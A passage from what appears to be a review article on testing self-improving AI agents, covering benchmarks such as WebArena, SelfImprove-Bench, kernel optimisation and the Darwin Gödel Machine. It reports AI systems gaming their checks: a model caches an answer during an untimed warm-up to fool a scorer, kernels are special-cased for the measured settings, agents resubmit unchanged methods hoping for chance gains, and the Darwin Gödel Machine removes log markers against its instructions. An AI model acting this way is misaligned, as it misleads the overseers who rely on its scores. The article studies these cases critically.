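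Evo-Bench's design also makes large gains more likely, because Huang and colleagues chose tasks on which better harnesses had tended to score higher in earlier trials. The same revisions would probably help less on an ordinary mix of tasks. They ran each experiment once. In one run, the scores of identical versions of a harness differed by up to 2.2 points on the validation tasks, so the half-point lead of GPT-5.6 Sol over Claude Opus 4.8 means little. When they repeated the process with two other models doing the tasks, the overall score rose in all four combinations they tried, but in one the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

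### Learning from a stream of tasks

Extra attempts are not a concern for an agent that tries each task once and carries what it has learned to the next. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank saves more general advice from both successes and failures. The agents used GPT-5-mini on the 812 website tasks in WebArena and were told after each task whether they had succeeded.

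Without memory, the agent solved an average of 54.8% of the tasks over three runs. With ReasoningBank it solved 56.3%, but the 1.5-point gain could have been due to chance (p = 0.23). Three more runs of each version gave similar averages and a p-value of 0.07.

Those runs used the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easy tasks in several parts of WebArena. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank solved 49.8% in one random order and 50.7% in another, an average loss of 4.5 points instead of the expected gain. Agent Workflow Memory lost 0.7 points in the usual order and 5 to 6 points when the tasks were shuffled. An agent that meets easy tasks first may build up sound advice before it reaches the hard ones, but few real users will send their requests in that order.

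Shuffling the tasks did not always hurt performance. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, ReasoningBank gained slightly in all three orders. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on WebArena, however, it gained 2 points in the usual order and lost 1 point in the one random order tested.

Memory can also make results less repeatable, because a chance event early in a run can affect later tasks. In one WebArena task, a map page failed to show driving directions, so the agent estimated the journey from the straight-line distance using the haversine formula. Its answer happened to be right, and it saved the method. It used the method again in later map tasks, and did so more often in runs where it had saved the method earlier. In 17 of 24 comparisons using GPT-5-mini, memory increased the variation between runs. The pattern was weaker with two other models, but their results also varied a lot between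 runs.

Ye and colleagues traced some of the bad advice to unclear instructions. The model that wrote the memories had no clear instruction that the agent could use only a web browser, so it kept recommending programming interfaces that the agent could not reach. In another task, a user with jaw pain from teeth grinding asked to see something that might help. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the shop, but it gave medical advice, failed, and saved a note about asking patients for more details.

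To reduce such mistakes, the researchers gave the memory writer each task's scoring criteria, error messages from the website, and clearer guidance on what to save. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first random order and from 50.7% to 51.8% in the second. Both scores were still below the 54.8% that the agent achieved without memory. The gains might be smaller in ordinary use, since users rarely supply scoring criteria.

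### Running a fair comparison

A fair test gives every method the same budget, measured in the resources the methods use most. Tokens are a good unit when most of the compute goes to running a language model, but a loop that relies on slow simulations also needs a limit on simulations. Every method should have the same prompts and feedback. If one method uses test results to choose its final answer, the others should be able to do so too.

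Comparing methods at several budgets also helps. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of three evolutionary methods depended on the total budget. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. The best way to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs also varied by task.

When no test can pick out the right answer, a simple alternative is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Gideoni and colleagues compared this majority vote with automatically designed agents on competition maths problems. All the designed agents did worse than the vote on the final test. The searches had scored each design only three times. When the researchers rescored the chosen designs ten times, the validation scores fell, as expected from the winner's curse. An apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve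 and random sampling also disappeared.

Rescoring one finished system measures only the noise in the test. To measure how much the loop's results vary, researchers have to repeat the whole loop from the start. Three repetitions may be too few. In the shopping part of WebArena, the gap between ReasoningBank's best and worst runs was 3.2 points after three runs and 8.0 after six.

If a system learns from one task to the next, some of those repetitions should use different random task orders. One run of WebArena with GPT-5-mini costs about $25, so three runs in each of three orders would cost roughly $225, plus a little for writing and reading the memories. The agent without memory starts every task afresh, so it needs repeated runs but no shuffling.

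## How far do gains carry beyond the tasks that produced them?

In the Terminal-Bench and Evo-Bench experiments, the held-out tasks came from the same benchmarks as the tasks used to improve the agents. A gain on such tasks could still disappear on harder tasks or tasks of another kind. Few researchers have checked this by testing the same improved agent on tasks that differ to varying degrees from those used to improve it. *SelfImprove-Bench*, by Xu and colleagues, does so with levels that run from the same tasks again (G0) to tasks that need a different ability (G4).

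### Six games at five distances

Two of the benchmark's six games, Farm and Combat, mainly require planning. In Farm, the agent decides what to plant, harvest and sell over a fixed number of days, and in Combat it buys cards and plays them against a series of enemies. Sweepmine and Hero require reasoning. Sweepmine is a version of Minesweeper with a limited number of actions, and Hero is a text adventure whose hidden rules the agent has to infer from examples. The exploration games, MC and Astray, use screenshots. In MC, the agent collects resources in Minecraft, and in Astray it guides a ball through a maze.

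Xu and colleagues ran three methods separately on each of six games, giving 18 method-game pairs. ACE revises a playbook of advice, AHE revises the prompt, tools and control code, and HyperAgents edits the agent's code. The underlying language model did not change, and the methods never had access to the test games.

| Level | Test games | Score rose | Score fell or stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
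| G0 | Practice games again | 10 of 18 | 8 |
| G1 | New games, same difficulty | 16 of 18 | 2 |
| G2 | New games, harder | 14 of 18 | 4 |
| G3 | Another game, same ability | 9 of 18 | 9 |
| G4 | Another game, different ability (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 | 3 |

G0 compares an agent's score on games it has already played with the score of the version that first played them, which had often improved already. This helps explain why the G0 figure is low, even though agents should do best on games they have already played. A fall at G0 therefore does not mean that the agent ended up worse than the original. On Sweepmine, for example, AHE's score on repeated games fell from 0.432 to 0.420, while its score on new games rose from 0.150 to 0.436.

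The largest gains were on Combat. AHE's score on new games rose from 0.674 to 1.427 and HyperAgents' from 0.597 to 1.433. (Scores can exceed 1 because the benchmark compares the agent with a search program that does not always find the best play.) On harder Combat games, AHE rose from 0.301 to 1.196 and HyperAgents from 0.233 to 1.314. Both methods had written a solver, a program that searches through possible plays for the one that leaves the most health. ACE can only write advice, and it wrote in its playbook that plans should be compared by remaining health. ACE's score rose from 0.533 to 0.592 on new games and from 0.227 to 0.385 on harder ones.

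Transfer between games depended on the direction. All three methods did better on Sweepmine after practising on Hero, but all three did slightly worse on Hero after practising on Sweepmine. HyperAgents scored 1.191 on Farm after practising only on Combat, compared with 1.179 after practising on Farm itself. The table of results has no margins of error, so small differences like this one mean little. MC and Astray also have only five fixed test tasks each.

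### How small headroom distorts a score

To compare gains across games, Xu and colleagues calculate the share of the *headroom* that the agent has closed, where headroom is the distance between its original score and a reference score:

$$H=\frac{s_a-s_b}{s_r-s_b}$$

Here $s_b$ is the score before the changes, $s_a$ the score after them, and $s_r$ the reference. An agent that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 with a reference of 1 has closed half its headroom.

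The measure becomes unstable when the agent starts close to the reference. AHE's score on repeated MC tasks fell by 0.175, from 0.903 to 0.728, but the headroom was only about 0.097, so the formula gives −179.4%. HyperAgents started at 0.278 on the same game, where an equal loss would give −24%. The measure is undefined for AHE's worst result, a drop from 1.000 to 0.600 on harder MC tasks, because the headroom was zero.

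The formula can also give nearly the same value for very different changes. AHE's score on new Farm games fell by 0.025, from 1.105 to 1.080, which gives −33.8%. After HyperAgents was optimised on MC, its score on Astray halved from 0.400 to 0.200, which gives −33.3%.

The percentages also depend on the reference score. For new Farm and Combat games, the published percentages imply a reference equal to HyperAgents' own final score. Its "100%" on those games therefore means that it did best in the comparison, not that it played perfectly. Practice on Combat could close 109.2% of the headroom on Farm because a system can score above that reference. Readers need the raw scores as well as the percentages.

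### Chess, Go, Hex and NetHack

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) followed agents over 20 or 40 rounds of practice. They froze the model's weights and started every game with an empty context, so an agent could carry forward only its saved *artefacts* (Python tools, written strategies and notes). After each round, the same model read the records of its training games and revised these files.

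The researchers' software accepted a revision if it passed structural checks and its tools loaded, whether or not it improved play. Because the software did not select versions by score, the winner's curse could not inflate the results, but harmful revisions could be accepted. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go, but in the final round it made an error in a tool and its score dropped sharply.

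In the harder of two chess settings, each version of the files played against Stockfish, a chess program with skill levels from 0 to 20. Each version played 16 training games at levels 1 to 8, 12 in-distribution held-out games at levels 3 to 8, and 12 out-of-distribution games at level 12. The model never saw the records or scores of the held-out games. The out-of-distribution games tested transfer to stronger opponents but not to other tasks, so they correspond roughly to G2.

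Claude Fable 5's score on the in-distribution chess games rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, averaged over the last five versions, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%. Several other models stayed close to their starting scores, and a few got worse.

Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. In Go on a 5×5 board, Claude Fable 5 went from 20% to 80% against opponents of the usual strength and from 0% to 50% against a stronger one. But in Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board, GPT-5.6 Sol gained more against the stronger opponent, going from 28.1% to 78.1%, compared with 40% to 77.5% against the usual ones. These figures are rough. A score based on 12 games without draws has a standard error of about 14 points when the true rate is 50%.

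NetHack is a much longer game in which the player explores a dungeon but sees only part of it. Each version of an agent played ten new games, which then became its training material. Only Claude Opus 5.5 showed a clear gain, from a mean score of about 2,000 in the first three rounds to about 6,000 in the last five. GPT-5.6 Sol had improved in the board games, but its NetHack score fell from about 570 to 420.

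Singh and colleagues also measure *plasticity*, the gain on in-distribution held-out games per dollar spent on learning. Over the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, compared with 57 for Claude Fable 5, even though Fable reached the highest score. The measure can help a developer with a limited budget choose a model, but it does not measure transfer to other tasks.

The experiment shows that the saved files helped in new games, but not that the agents learned the files' contents from playing. A frontier model could probably write a chess program before its first game, and the practice rounds gave it computation to do so. Testing whether playing mattered would require agents with the same budget for writing tools but no feedback from games, and the experiment did not include any.

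### Missing, unused and inadequate artefacts

When an agent kept making mistakes, Singh and colleagues asked whether it had saved anything that covered each mistake and, if so, whether it had used what it saved. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged both from the game records, and the researchers counted a file as used only if the logs showed the agent reading or running it.

Some models rarely used the artefacts they had saved. At chess moves where a saved artefact was relevant, GPT-5.6 Luna used none 98% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro used none 87% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and three of the Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) used none only 2 to 6% of the time. These four made about 0.16 identified mistakes per relevant move, compared with 0.38 for the other models. Between 83 and 99% of their remaining mistakes happened while they were using a relevant artefact, so for them the problem was the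 artefact's quality or how they applied it. In Go and Hex, models also often made mistakes that no saved artefact covered.

A system can use an artefact often and still improve little or get worse. Claude Opus 4.8 used its files at nearly every chess move but improved only modestly. In Go, it came to use a file without an identified mistake in 93% of its decisions, but its score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%.

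The files show that some fixes carry over better than others because they apply to more positions. GPT-5.6 Sol lost a training game after a poor third move with its queen, so it added that exact position and move to an "avoid" list in its chess program. Two rounds later, the same position came up in a held-out game and the program chose a better move. When the researchers removed the entry, the program made the same mistake again. The entry works only in that position. The program also rejects any move that would allow checkmate on the next turn if a safe alternative exists, and that check can help in any game.

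Other artefacts did not work as intended. GPT-5.5 accumulated notes and code against capturing a certain pawn too early, but its list of prepared opening moves supplied the capture before the code could block it. GPT-5.6 Luna had been running out of model calls, so it wrote itself an instruction to play the first move on the list of legal moves. In the last round, it chose 65% of its moves in held-out games this way.

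### From one research task to another

Lessons from research work may be harder to reuse than lessons from games, which have fixed rules. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 long tasks in AI research and engineering. In each task, the agent has several hours to improve a program that works but is slow or weak, and the result is scored automatically between 0 and 1.

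The researchers first measured how much experience helps within a single task. They stopped each run near its midpoint and continued it in two ways. One agent kept everything, while the other received the same program with the conversation, notes and code comments erased. Over 32 tasks, the effect of experience on the average score of the next saved version ranged from −0.013 for Kimi-K2.7-Code to +0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Experience usually helped the agent avoid approaches it knew had failed, but sometimes the agent stuck to an earlier wrong conclusion.

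In the second experiment, each model wrote a short file of lessons from one completed task and used it on other tasks in the same category. Average scores over 19 target tasks rose by as much as 0.093, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and fell by as much as 0.017, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model overall, gained only 0.001. DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about checking constraints and returning to an earlier version when a change fails. 13 of its 57 attempts scored zero without the lessons, and none did with them.

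More specific lessons could do harm. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned to save results for reuse and spent six rounds applying this to a text-comparison task. Nearly all the inputs were different, so the saved results were rarely useful and storing them took extra time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned a way to fool the scorer, and the trick transferred to a new task, computing SHA-256, a standard hash function. Its program stored the answer during an untimed warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.620, but the computation was no faster and the gain was entirely scoring error.

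Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 revise a harness over four rounds, using three tasks about making computer systems faster. They then froze the harness and tested it in settings increasingly different from the original. With LongCat-2.0, the average gain was 0.12 on those three tasks and 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. With GPT-5.5, it was 0.03 on system tasks. There was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of tasks, even though the new instructions sounded general, such as working out what the scorer rewards, trying a larger change when progress stalls, and restoring the best version before finishing.

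### Does a method that works on one benchmark work on others?

An improvement method can itself fail to generalise, even when researchers run it afresh on each benchmark. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) compares several methods that revise an agent's written guidance. The baseline, ReAct, is a plain agent without such guidance. The paper's own method, RSEA, rewrites a strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures, and keeps a new version only if it scores higher on separate validation tasks.

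| Method | ALFWorld: household tasks in text, % | GAIA: questions needing tools, % | τ-bench: customer service, % | WebShop: online shopping, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (baseline) | 64.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 0.429 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 65.4 | – | 51.7 | 0.460 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 70.7 | – | 36.7 | 0.136 |
| RSEA | 69.3 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 0.437 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a page of advice as it works, had the best score on ALFWorld and by far the worst on WebShop. RSEA helped on ALFWorld and made no statistically significant difference elsewhere. On WebShop, RSEA rejected every revision and returned the unmodified agent, so the difference between the two scores, 0.437 and 0.429, is noise. The benchmarks other than ALFWorld had 30 to 100 test tasks and were run with a larger model, which may explain some of the contrast.

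Nguyen and colleagues attribute RSEA's reliability to its validation step. When they removed the step on ALFWorld and selected versions on the same tasks used to write them, the selection score reached 100% but the test score was 66.7%. The test score was 67.3% with the validation step and 63.6% with no guidance. The step therefore exposed a 33-point overstatement but improved the agent by only 0.6 points. It may matter more on a benchmark like WebShop, where bad guidance does more damage. Dynamic Cheatsheet's collapse on WebShop doesn't prove this, because Dynamic Cheatsheet differs from RSEA in too many other ways.

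### Fast programs that are fast only in the test

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Engineers want kernels to be fast for many sizes and kinds of data, but a search for faster ones can time them on only a few. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied language models optimising kernels under these conditions.

The experiment used 22 tasks for an Apple processor, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. In each round, a model saw the best kernel so far with its measured speeds and wrote a new version, which replaced the old one only if it was better. This is the simplest kind of search loop that keeps improvements, and Gallego's earlier benchmark *Metal-Sci* (2026) describes it as one parent and one child per round. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final kernel once on a setting the loop had never run, such as a different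 size, set of parameters or distribution of data.

The searches produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the originals on the measured settings. On the held-out setting, 37 of them were correct and still at least 5% faster. Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to tuning for the measured settings, three to a strategy that suited the measured data, and two to wrong answers from code that the loop had never run. In the other two, the held-out setting was already close to the hardware's limit, so even a good change could not speed it up.

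| Task | Model | Speed relative to original, measured settings | Speed relative to original, held-out setting | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× | A special path for the one polynomial degree measured |
| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95× | 0.23× | A fast path for the measured sizes and a slow one for the rest |
| Binary multiplication | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.10× | 0.34× | A rewritten routine that needs too much fast memory when used more often |
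| LogUp-GKR | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | Wrong answers | A wrong constant in a path that the search never ran |
| Keccak hash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4× | 15.7× | A special path for the held-out setting, which the task description had revealed |

Nobody had asked the models to exploit the test, and the instructions for the sumcheck task prohibited hard-coding the measured values. Claude Opus 4.7 complied by writing a kernel that read the degree at runtime, but the kernel switched to a special path when the degree was 2, the only degree the loop measured.

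The Keccak result counts as a successful transfer, but it depended on a mistake in the task description. Three descriptions revealed the held-out setting, and models wrote special code for it in all three tasks. When Gallego removed these hints and repeated the searches, the special code disappeared. On one of the tasks, GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the held-out setting with the hint and 0.68 times without it. The overall success rate on these tasks did not change, since many kernels would have transferred anyway.

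A kernel can also count as a success despite losing most of its speedup on held-out data. One of Claude Opus 4.7's kernels was 8.36 times as fast on evenly distributed data but only 1.18 times as fast on the uneven held-out data, which still passes the 5% threshold. The exact failure rate is uncertain because the study used one processor and generally one search per model and task. In a repeat of the sumcheck search, Claude found a different shortcut that failed to almost the same extent.

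### Reducing several alignment failures at once

The gains in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, carried further. In this Anthropic study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 developed ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

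For each failure, five agents shared results as they tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but could not see the test examples. The overall score was the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each benchmark,

$$G=(H_1H_2\cdots H_B)^{1/B},$$

with a score of zero if any benchmark failed to improve. A method that closed half the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 33%. The researchers used only benchmarks on which the original model scored below 0.9, which avoids the distortion in the MC example.

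The researchers kept one further benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. For power-seeking, it was a set of new text-adventure games from a benchmark the agents had optimised. For hallucination, it was a different dataset, and for prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions meant to hijack the model, it involved using tools. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers had chosen these benchmarks to test the same mechanism in new circumstances, so a model trained not to lie under pressure, for example, was not tested on whether it would refuse an instruction to lie.

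The researchers next used the held-out scores to choose one leading method for each failure. Because those scores had now influenced a choice, they tested the chosen methods again with Petri, and used the results only for evaluation. Petri is an automated audit in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the audits, so this evidence depends heavily on one judge.

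The training weakened other abilities. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten chosen models, and for five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The study's safeguard rejected a method only if the loss was statistically clear, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points.

The agents also tried to exploit noise. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 submitted methods as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheating submissions became a reported result.

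In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 until it scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 optimised the audit score directly, so the 65% is a selection score.

### What predicts transfer?

Gains tend to shrink as tasks become less similar to the ones that produced them. The revised harness in *Beyond Final Scores* helped less at each step away from its original tasks, and the share of gains in *SelfImprove-Bench* fell from 16 of 18 on new games to 9 of 18 on other games. But Hex and the transfer from Combat to Farm show that a gain can be larger on less similar tasks.

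Variety in the practice tasks seems to matter more than difficulty. When HyperAgents practised on a single Combat game, it scored 0.772 on new games and 0.507 on harder ones. When it practised on varied games of medium difficulty, it scored 1.433 and 1.314. Adding harder games to the practice lowered both scores, although on Hero it improved results on new games of medium difficulty. The alignment experiments also suggest that variety matters, since agents that optimised a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

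Gains also tend to carry further when a change computes an answer from the current case instead of matching it to an earlier one. The Combat solver and the checkmate test do this, while the list of chess positions and the special path in the sumcheck kernel do not. All four are code, so putting a lesson into code does not by itself make it general.

A third pattern is that a fix helps on new tasks where the same defect occurs. The web search tools in Evo-Bench raised scores on search tasks because the original agent had none. RSEA's rule about switching on a desk lamp before examining an object contributed to a rise from 6.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld's examination tasks, while success on cleaning tasks fell by 6.5 points. This pattern could also explain why DeepSeek gained so much from lessons on avoiding failed submissions. However, the pattern is an interpretation of separate results, and none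 of these studies deliberately varied the defects.

The size of a gain on the original task is a poor predictor of how far it carries. The kernel that became 36.5 times as fast gave wrong answers on the held-out setting, while ACE gained little on Combat but then improved from 0.997 to 1.123 on Farm. A model's strength is not a reliable predictor either. DeepSeek had the lowest starting scores in the lessons experiment and gained the most.

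Saved advice that looks general may still not help on other tasks. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label 915 changes that the three methods had kept. It judged 36.5% of HyperAgents' changes useful beyond the game that produced them, compared with 14.2% for ACE and 7.8% for AHE. But when the agents moved to another game requiring the same ability, HyperAgents improved in two of six cases, AHE in three and ACE in four.

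## How have published agents that rewrite their own code been tested?

Most published claims of self-improvement come from the people who built the system, who also choose how to test it. Chen and colleagues read these papers in full for *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* to see what tests they report. They found 173 preprints and kept the 114 whose developers had run an improvement loop, reported an experiment on the result and claimed an improvement. A failed loop did not exclude a paper. Of the 114 studies, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving, and 24 mention recursive self-improvement only as motivation. The systems change many things besides code, including prompts, training data and model weights.

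### What the 90 papers report

Of the 90 studies, 81 (90%) report some test beyond the tasks used for development, but only 54 (60%) report results on tasks that played no part in any selection. Of the other 27 that report a further test, 14 also used their test tasks to make choices such as which saved version to report. In another 5, only part of the headline result came from held-out tasks, and 8 did not explain how the test tasks related to the loop.

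Repeated runs are much rarer. Only 20 studies (22%) ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results separately from the development score. In 66 studies, the developers report one run or do not say how many, so the published system may come from an unusually lucky run. Only 10 studies give both development and held-out scores for the same rounds, which readers need to see whether the two diverge.

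These figures rely mostly on the language model's reading of the papers, which the human check showed to be too generous. In the random sample of 30 papers, the model and the human coder disagreed on 177 of 900 items. A third reader, who did not know which answers came from the model, agreed with the human on 174. The model found tests on unused tasks in 66% of the 29 sampled papers that remained eligible, but the corrected figure was 41%. Among the 22 of these papers that call their systems recursively self-improving, the corrected figure was 45%, and 14% reported repeated, separately tested runs.

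Chen and colleagues clarified their rules and had the model classify the remaining papers again, but no person checked most of those answers. The 45% figure is more reliable than the 60% but comes from only 22 papers, so the true share could plausibly be from about 27% to 65%. The human-checked figure for repeated runs is even lower than the model's, so the finding that they are scarce does not depend on the model's reading.

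The sample also suggests many papers describe their results too broadly. In 55% of the 22 papers, the title, abstract or introduction presented a wider scope than the experiments covered, compared with 30% of all 90 studies.

### Gains that other tests did not confirm

In 24 of the 114 studies, the developers' own experiments include a development gain that another test only partly confirmed or did not confirm. This proportion is not a failure rate, because most studies do not report the pairs of scores needed to detect a disagreement, and 6 of the 24 cases concern a baseline or a rejected variant rather than the proposed system.

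In some cases, gains faded as the loop continued. ECG-RSI, which improves a model that reads electrocardiograms, cut the model's error rate on the feedback set from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds, but the successive gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points. Three of those benchmarks got worse in the last round. DataFoundry, which improves how training data is prepared, did best after two rounds. A third round lowered its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3.

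In other cases, the selection score was misleading about which version to prefer. RRSI, a method for revising harnesses, includes rules that discourage overfitting. A variant without those rules had the highest selection score of any tested, 92.8, but its average on out-of-distribution tasks was within a point of the original harness's.

In a third group, the scores depend on the judge. In a system called MASS, one model did the tasks, evaluated the results and revised the workflow. Its scores rose when language models marked its work, but on two benchmarks with executable tests they fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

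### How the Darwin Gödel Machine searches

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known coding agent that rewrites itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the DGM uses benchmark scores instead.

The search began with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the software picked an agent from an archive, and OpenAI's o1 model read the record of a task the agent had failed and suggested one improvement. The agent then made that change to its own code. The new version entered the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored poorly, because a weak version might lead to a strong one later.

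Scores affect the search through the choice of which agent to modify next. An agent that solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working direct descendants gets the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

and its chance of selection is proportional to this weight. Before it has any descendants, an agent with a score of 50% is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 20%. Once it has nine descendants, its advantage is gone.

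The DGM cannot rewrite its whole self-improvement process. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the step that turns test results into instructions is human-written and fixed. The rules for choosing agents from the archive are also fixed.

### Which tasks are in the DGM's headline scores?

One run used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real Python projects. Every new agent attempted 10 tasks, and those that could edit code attempted 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two then attempted another 140. The published rise from 20.0% to 50.0% comes from these same tasks, so it is a gain on the tasks used to select agents. The 140 extra tasks influenced fewer decisions than the first 60, but they also helped identify the best agent.

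Luck is unlikely to explain most of this rise. If 81 agents all had a true success rate of 20%, the best score among them on 60 tasks would overstate that rate by only about 12 points on average. But the agents could still have adapted to those particular tasks. When o1 diagnosed a failure, it received the official tests for that task, which the agent never did. Zhang and colleagues instructed o1 to suggest improvements that would help with any project, and they found no memorised solutions when they inspected the logs and code changes by hand.

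The second run used Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The researchers then tested the original agent and the best new one on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%.

The full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of the scores without them. If the agents solved the same search tasks both times, the original agent solved about 25 of the other 175 exercises and the new one solved about 50, a rise from 14% to 29%. About 14 of the 24 points therefore carried over to exercises the search had not used.

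### What the DGM's transfer tests add

Zhang and colleagues also tried the new agents with other models and on the other benchmark. All scores in the table are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark used for the search | Test | Model used in the test | Original agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
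| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The third row is the strongest evidence of a general improvement. The agent developed on SWE-bench had used a different model and no Polyglot tasks during development, yet it gained almost as much on Polyglot as the agent developed on that benchmark. The agent developed on Polyglot gained only nine tasks out of 200 on SWE-bench, which could easily be noise.

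The first two rows show that the changes helped other models, but the test tasks include those that guided the search. In the last two rows, each gain amounts to only about three exercises, though Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the gains carry over to other models. The original agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored higher on Polyglot than the final agent with o3-mini, so changing the model had a larger effect than 80 iterations of rewriting.

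In another test, the researchers ran the search mainly on Python exercises and then tried the resulting agent on the other languages. It did about as well there as an agent developed on all the languages, so the improvements were not specific to Python.

Part of the gain may come from extra computation. Some rewrites improved the agent's tools, for example by letting it replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and had another model choose the best result. Measuring the effect of the better tools alone would require giving the original agent the same number of attempts.

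The comparisons between search methods have a similar weakness, because they use selection scores. The DGM scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 39.7% for a search that always modified the highest-scoring agent and 39.0% for one that always used the original agent to make the changes. The DGM's run cost about $22,000, and the run that used the original agent cost about $10,000. On Polyglot, which is much cheaper, three DGM runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The search therefore reaches a high selection score fairly reliably, but this is weaker evidence about performance on new tasks.

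The DGM also gamed a check in a separate case study. Zhang and colleagues had asked it to reduce agents' false claims to have run a tool. The program that detected these claims relied on markers in the agent's logs. One version removed the markers, against its instructions, which raised its score without fixing the problem. The removal could be traced because the archive keeps every code change.

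### ADAS, SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine

Similar projects differ in how carefully they separate search from testing. ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) uses a fixed agent to write new ones. In its experiment on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the developers used 20 tasks to guide the search and 60 others to test the results. Chen and colleagues still classify the separation as partial because the developers used test accuracy to choose which agents to try in other settings. Selecting agents this way biases their original test scores upward, although their scores in the new settings can still be informative.

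SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, rewrites its own code and continues from the best version so far. Its main results come from the tasks that guided the rewriting, and Chen and colleagues found no test of it on other tasks. The results therefore show improvement only at the first level of the scale in *SelfImprove-Bench*, where an agent repeats the tasks it practised on.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses which agents to modify by how well their descendants do. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it combines the results of all of an agent's descendants and samples from the range of success rates consistent with them. An agent with few results has a wide range, so HGM still occasionally chooses it. HGM's developers searched on SWE-bench Verified and tested the final agent on SWE-bench Lite. Both are subsets of the same collection of software problems, so this is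 an in-distribution test.

The Mendel Gödel Machine paper later compared its own system with HGM by testing both final agents on less familiar tasks, from SWE-bench Pro. HGM's agent scored 3.4 points lower than before its changes, while the Mendel agent scored 10.0 points higher. The Mendel system's accuracy had risen much more on its 60 search tasks, from 50.8% to 93.2%. A competing team ran HGM for this comparison, so HGM might have done better with settings chosen by its own developers.

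### AIDE² and its three kinds of score

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated the scores more carefully. Its system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program, such as one that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

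The research agent sees a *public* score for each program it tries. When its budget runs out, it submits one program, and the researchers' software gives that program a *private* score on data the research agent has not seen. The research agent's grade is its average private score over all the selection tasks, and the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it raises this grade.

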